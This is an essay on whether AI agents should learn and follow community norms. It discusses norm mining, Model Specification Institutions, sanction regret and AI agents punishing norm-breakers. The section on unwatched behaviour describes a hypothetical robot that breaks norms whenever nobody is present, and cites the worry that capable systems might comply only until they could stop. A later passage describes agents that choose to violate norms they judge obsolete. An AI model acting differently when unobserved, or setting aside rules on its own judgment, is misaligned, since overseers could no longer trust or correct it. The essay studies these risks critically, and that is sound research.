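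*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* criticises inverse reinforcement learning for assuming that preferences stay fixed. If someone used to choose rock music and now chooses electronic music, her tastes may have changed, but a learner with one fixed reward function can't represent that change. Designers could let the reward function vary with time or context, but they would then have to specify how.

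The theory also separates explicit norms, which people can state, from implicit ones, which they can follow but can't put into words. Most people know when someone is standing too close but couldn't give a rule for it. If many norms are like this, a norm-mining system that writes its results as sentences will lose part of what it has learned, and examples may be a better specification than rules.

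The researchers argue that their theory is simpler than its rivals because it needs only one mechanism and no reward function. That is debatable, because that mechanism is a network that has absorbed an entire culture. And even if the theory is right about how people behave, it doesn't follow that AI systems should copy them.

### What people do and what they would defend

Suppose the library's guards search the bags of visitors from one ethnic minority and let everyone else through, and colleagues rebuke any guard who forgets. A norm miner would find this norm as easily as the carpet rule, because guards follow it consistently and their colleagues enforce it. In their theory of appropriateness, Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that norms need not be fair or efficient, and that people may keep to a rule they disagree with because of coercion or inertia, or because powerful people benefit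 from it. A norm can even survive when nobody privately supports it, as with the landlords who overestimated each other's disapproval of unmarried couples.

*Social rules for agent systems* (2020) distinguishes social norms, which people follow because others do, from moral norms, on which the behaviour of others has little or no influence. This distinction makes the problem worse, because a visitor who thinks the searches are wrong may hold a moral norm against them that a miner won't detect unless she acts on it.

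Contractualists reply that AI systems should follow what people would agree to after fair deliberation, and that existing norms are only a starting point. This would exclude the searches, but nobody can observe such a hypothetical agreement, whereas a miner can observe existing norms. A simple majority vote would also let 60% of the population exploit the other 40%, while requiring everyone to agree would let one person block any change. Designers would have to set some protections before the deliberation starts, and those protections could not come from mining.

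Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell draw on Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined fair-minded observer of one's own conduct. Smith's moral person avoids whatever deserves blame, even if nobody would actually blame her. But the researchers' formal measure of compliance counts departures from the community's classification of behaviour. By that measure, a robot that searched every minority visitor's bag would comply perfectly if the community approved of the searches. To prevent such outcomes, they rely on democracy, requiring that the institutions that classify behaviour respect people's equal worth and answer to the community's members. These institutions, rather than norm-following itself, would therefore have to rule out unjust norms.

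### The letter of a norm and its purpose

Suppose a library has a rule, "no wheels on the carpet", to protect an old carpet. A heavy robot with steel feet could ruin the carpet without breaking the rule. A robot on wheels that follows the rule might fail to bring a fire extinguisher across the carpet during a fire.

An agent can comply with a norm at three levels. It can follow the literal words, it can also respect the unstated conditions that everyone takes for granted, or it can work out what the norm is for and propose changes where the words no longer serve that purpose. Critics of norm-following say that only the third level would be good enough, and that it requires almost everything that learning human values would require. Supporters answer that most AI systems will have limited roles, and that the unstated terms of one role are much easier to learn than everybody's values. This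 is plausible for a library robot, but less so for an AI system that advises a government, because almost any human value might bear on its decisions.

A norm's purpose can also be hard to find. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* describes a 2021 study of the Hadza, whose bows provide most of the meat in their diet. Expert bow makers were unaware of some of the trade-offs in their designs, and most justified their choices as the Hadza way or what the elders had taught them. Silly rules may have no purpose beyond supporting enforcement in general. An agent that invents a purpose for such a rule could give itself exceptions that nobody else would accept. It would be safer for the robot to treat its guess about the purpose as a reason to ask for an exception, though perhaps not in an emergency.

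### Whose norms, and which situations

Most people belong to several communities at once, such as a household, a workplace and a country. When their norms conflict, someone has to decide which norm applies. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell point out that constitutions settle some of these conflicts. In the United States, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly, but it may not physically abuse children.

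Leibo and colleagues stress that a community's norms also affect outsiders. In one of their examples, a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. A norm-mining system could learn the norms of both the baker's community and the couple's, but more data from either wouldn't show which should prevail. The behaviour such a system observes also depends on who gets to take part. If library staff turn homeless people away at the door, a robot inside will learn the library's norms without seeing how those people would behave or what they would object to.

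Existing norms may also fail to cover what highly capable AI systems can do. For example, anyone may write to a member of parliament, and this works partly because writing letters takes time. An AI system that sent a million individually written letters wouldn't break the existing norm, but it could make writing to members useless. Norm mining can't fill this gap, because there are no past reactions to such behaviour to learn from.

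One response is for an agent to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Another is to introduce AI systems gradually into familiar roles, so that norms have time to adapt. Both would help with the letters, but the second works only if new capabilities arrive slowly enough.

### Norms as classification and punishment

The research agenda of Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell builds on a theory that Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast published in 2012. Most theories of norms are about why people comply, but this one is about why people who aren't directly affected by violations punish them, and how they come to punish the same things. If they do this reliably, self-interest is enough to make others comply. Punishment here means any negative sanction, not just formal penalties.

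The theory separates two parts of a norm:

- Classification labels each behaviour as punishable or not. In a small group, the labels may exist only in people's behaviour and beliefs, and the researchers call such an order "culture". Larger and more diverse groups have more disagreements about what is acceptable, so they need an identifiable authority, such as a council of elders or a court, to settle them.
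- Decentralised punishment is what ordinary members do to people who engage in behaviour with the "punishable" label. Even a modern state depends on it, because laws have no effect if police, judges and voters all refuse to act on them.

Everyone in a given domain has to share the same classification, or people will punish different things. Hadfield and Weingast showed that an authority can coordinate punishment stably only if its classifications have features such as clarity, generality and neutrality, which are close to what legal philosophers call the rule of law. People can coordinate on a ruling that many of them think is wrong, so this is compatible with Leibo and colleagues' emphasis on lasting disagreement.

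The theory implies that sanctions matter more than compliance for norm mining, and that a newcomer should find out whom the group looks to for rulings. Hadfield calls these authorities "altars" in her talk. An altar has authority because all the members know that the others will follow it when deciding what to punish. If a library robot learned that everyone defers to the head librarian, it could ask her one question instead of watching for weeks.

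### Model Specification Institutions

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem using the example of an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. The retailer tells it to consider price, quality and reliability. Then a local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election, or a supplier that is running late offers to make a false report to regulators about a competitor. The retailer's instructions don't cover these cases, and the agent makes too many decisions for a person to supervise each one.

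They suggest adapting some existing institutions. Certificate authorities, which now verify the identity of websites, could also certify that an agent meets certain standards of behaviour. They also propose a new kind, Model Specification Institutions, which would issue authoritative classifications for AI agents. Such an institution would work roughly as follows:

1. A procedure that the community controls selects a body such as a citizens' assembly, an expert panel or a jury. AI developers don't choose the members.
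2. This body writes and maintains a document that sets out the standards.
3. The institution produces examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and reward models that developers can use in training.
4. An agent that meets an unclear case can submit it while it is working. It gets a judgement from a human jury or a prediction of what a jury would decide. Real juries regularly decide actual cases to keep the predictions accurate.

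A retailers' association could set up an institution of this kind and commit its members' agents to resisting political pressure. A state could run another that tells agents whether a court order is valid.

The proposal would give agents answers about cases that have never come up and a procedure for changing the rules, neither of which mining alone can provide. But on the researchers' own theory, an institution has authority only if people expect each other to follow it, and a new institution starts without that expectation. An association of retailers might also favour retailers, even in rulings that mainly affect suppliers. And because juries are slow, most agents would probably receive predicted verdicts. Errors in those predictions could affect thousands of decisions before a real jury heard a similar case.

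Norm mining could serve as a check. If a miner found that people routinely ignored a ruling, either the ruling or the practice would need attention.

### When nobody is watching

A system that learns norms from sanctions may learn only to avoid sanctions. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell therefore distinguish normative competence from normative compliance. An agent is competent if, once sanctions are counted, it does nearly as well as an agent that knows which actions the community classifies as punishable and how people enforce those classifications. It is compliant if it respects the classifications even when nobody is likely to punish a violation. They measure compliance by sanction regret, which counts the extra punishable actions an agent takes compared with the community's standard behaviour and gives later actions less weight.

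Suppose again that the library robot loses 2 points for walking round the carpet and 10 for being sanctioned. When the librarian is out, the chance that anyone reacts is 5%, so the robot loses half a point on average by crossing. If sanctions are its only reason not to cross, it will cross. If she is out for 400 of 1,000 trips, the robot will cross 400 times and receive about 20 sanctions. Its record looks fairly good to the people in the library, but if visitors never cross, its sanction regret is 400.

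Designers can penalise the violation itself, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan do, so that the expected penalty doesn't depend on who is present. This helps only if training gives the agent the aim of avoiding violations, which behavioural tests can't establish. Critics worry that more capable systems might comply only until they were powerful enough to stop. Norms offer no special protection against this. Sanction regret is also hard to measure, because someone would have to know about every violation that went unpunished.

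### Should AI agents punish?

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want AI agents to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to do business with companies that flout the law. Otherwise, they argue, people will have less reason to follow norms as AI agents replace human customers and business partners.

In an invented example, a supplier can save £10,000 by ignoring a court order. It has ten customers, each worth £5,000 in profit, and each has a 30% chance of leaving if the supplier ignores the order. The expected loss is £15,000, so it pays to obey. If eight of the customers hand their purchasing to AI agents that consider only price and quality, the expected loss falls to £3,000 and ignoring the order becomes profitable.

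The argument is good but incomplete, because some risks are greater when AI agents do the punishing than when people do. One is that the agents may all make the same mistake at once. If ten human customers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that an innocent supplier broke the law, the supplier loses one customer on average and will almost never lose all ten. If the customers are ten copies of the same model judging the same evidence, the supplier could have a 10% chance of losing them all.

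AI agents could also punish far more consistently than people do. People overlook many small violations because confronting someone is unpleasant, and this leaves room for mistakes and harmless nonconformity. Agents that recorded and shared every violation could come close to social scoring. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* opens its case study of implicit social scoring with a discussion of norms among AI agents, and warns that such norms carry risks as well as promise.

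A community's rules about punishing may also exclude robots, since many people would accept a rebuke from a librarian but not from a robot. And if a norm is unjust, agents that enforce it make it harder to resist. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell recognise part of this danger. They don't want agents to pressure business partners over party politics, and they speak of fair punishment. But in some of their scenarios, the agent has to decide whether an accusation on social media is enough to drop a supplier, and unfair punishment is most likely in such cases.

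Agents have milder options. The simulated agents in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024) can respond to a violation with a hint. A purchasing agent could refuse to deal with a supplier only if a court has ruled against it, give its reason, and leave other cases to its human principal. The supplier in the example ignored a court order, so this would restore much of the incentive without letting the agent act on rumours.

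### Keeping norms open to change

Norms change partly because people break them. Stańczak and colleagues mention remote work, which many employers used to regard as unprofessional and now accept. A language model whose training data came mostly from before the Covid-19 pandemic might still advise against it.

Newer data would fix the problem in that example, but AI systems can also slow the change. Suppose 20% of library visitors have started to cross the carpet, and the rest would join them if they saw at least one trip in five go that way. Robots that have correctly inferred the old norm always go round. If they make half of all trips, only 10% of trips cross the carpet, so the other visitors never join in and the old norm persists.

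One possible solution is to let agents judge norms for themselves. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) distinguishes agents that can only decide whether to comply from "value-aware" agents, which can also reason about the values behind a norm and help revise it. Alcaraz reviews designs for agents that can deliberately violate norms when they conflict, or adapt when norms become obsolete. Such an agent could help with the carpet, but it might also decide that an inconvenient norm was obsolete.

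A more cautious approach would use AI systems only to monitor norms and suggest revisions, and leave the decision to people. But if only the staff decided, they might keep a rule that most visitors had come to dislike, so visitors would need a say too.

### Targets set in advance

The main alternatives to using a community's norms as the specification give an AI system a target before it enters the community. Preference learning trains it on people's choices between possible answers. Constitutional AI trains it on written principles. Proposals for law-following AI would have it obey the law. The table applies these approaches to another of the supplier cases. A lower court has found a long-standing supplier guilty of not paying taxes, and the retailer's agent must decide whether to keep buying from it.

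| Target | What guides the agent | What remains unclear | What mined norms could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | People's ratings of similar decisions | Whether raters disapproved of the supplier or just liked another one's prices | Whether buyers in general disapprove of such suppliers |
| Written constitution | A principle such as "support the rule of law" | Whether a ruling that may still go to appeal is enough | How companies have treated suppliers after similar rulings |
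| Law | Rules about whom the retailer may deal with | What to do if the law allows both options | Which of the lawful options people regard as acceptable |

Like MORAL, preference learning usually infers scores from people's choices, but a score can't show why somebody disliked an answer. A rater may reject an insult because it would be rude in customer service, though fine in a film script. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes an assistant that writes comedy from one that represents a company. Information about norms would help separate such judgements from personal taste. Preferences, in turn, can reveal private objections that people don't dare to act on.

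Hadfield objects to constitutions for AI on the grounds that a principle such as due process means little without institutions to interpret it. Mined norms could supply some of that interpretation by showing how people apply a principle in ordinary cases. A constitution could also rule out norms that a miner should never pass on, such as the discriminatory bag searches.

Laws have the advantage of being public and having recognised procedures for changing them. Mined norms can conflict with them. If most drivers go slightly over the speed limit and nobody objects, a miner will infer that slight speeding is acceptable. A repealed law may also survive as a habit, as *Social rules for agent systems* notes, so an agent could keep obeying a rule the legislature has abolished.

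Laws and basic rights could reasonably set the limits, with mined norms guiding the agent within them and individual preferences deciding whatever the norms leave open. A library robot could then learn the carpet rule from visitors, but it would not learn from them whom to search. This arrangement is weakest where the law is unjust or officials ignore it. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell imagine a government that presses private employers to dismiss people who oppose decrees that no legislature has endorsed. Whether employers resist depends largely on how they expect their peers to judge resistance, and an agent that mined the norms of employers who had already complied would learn to comply too.
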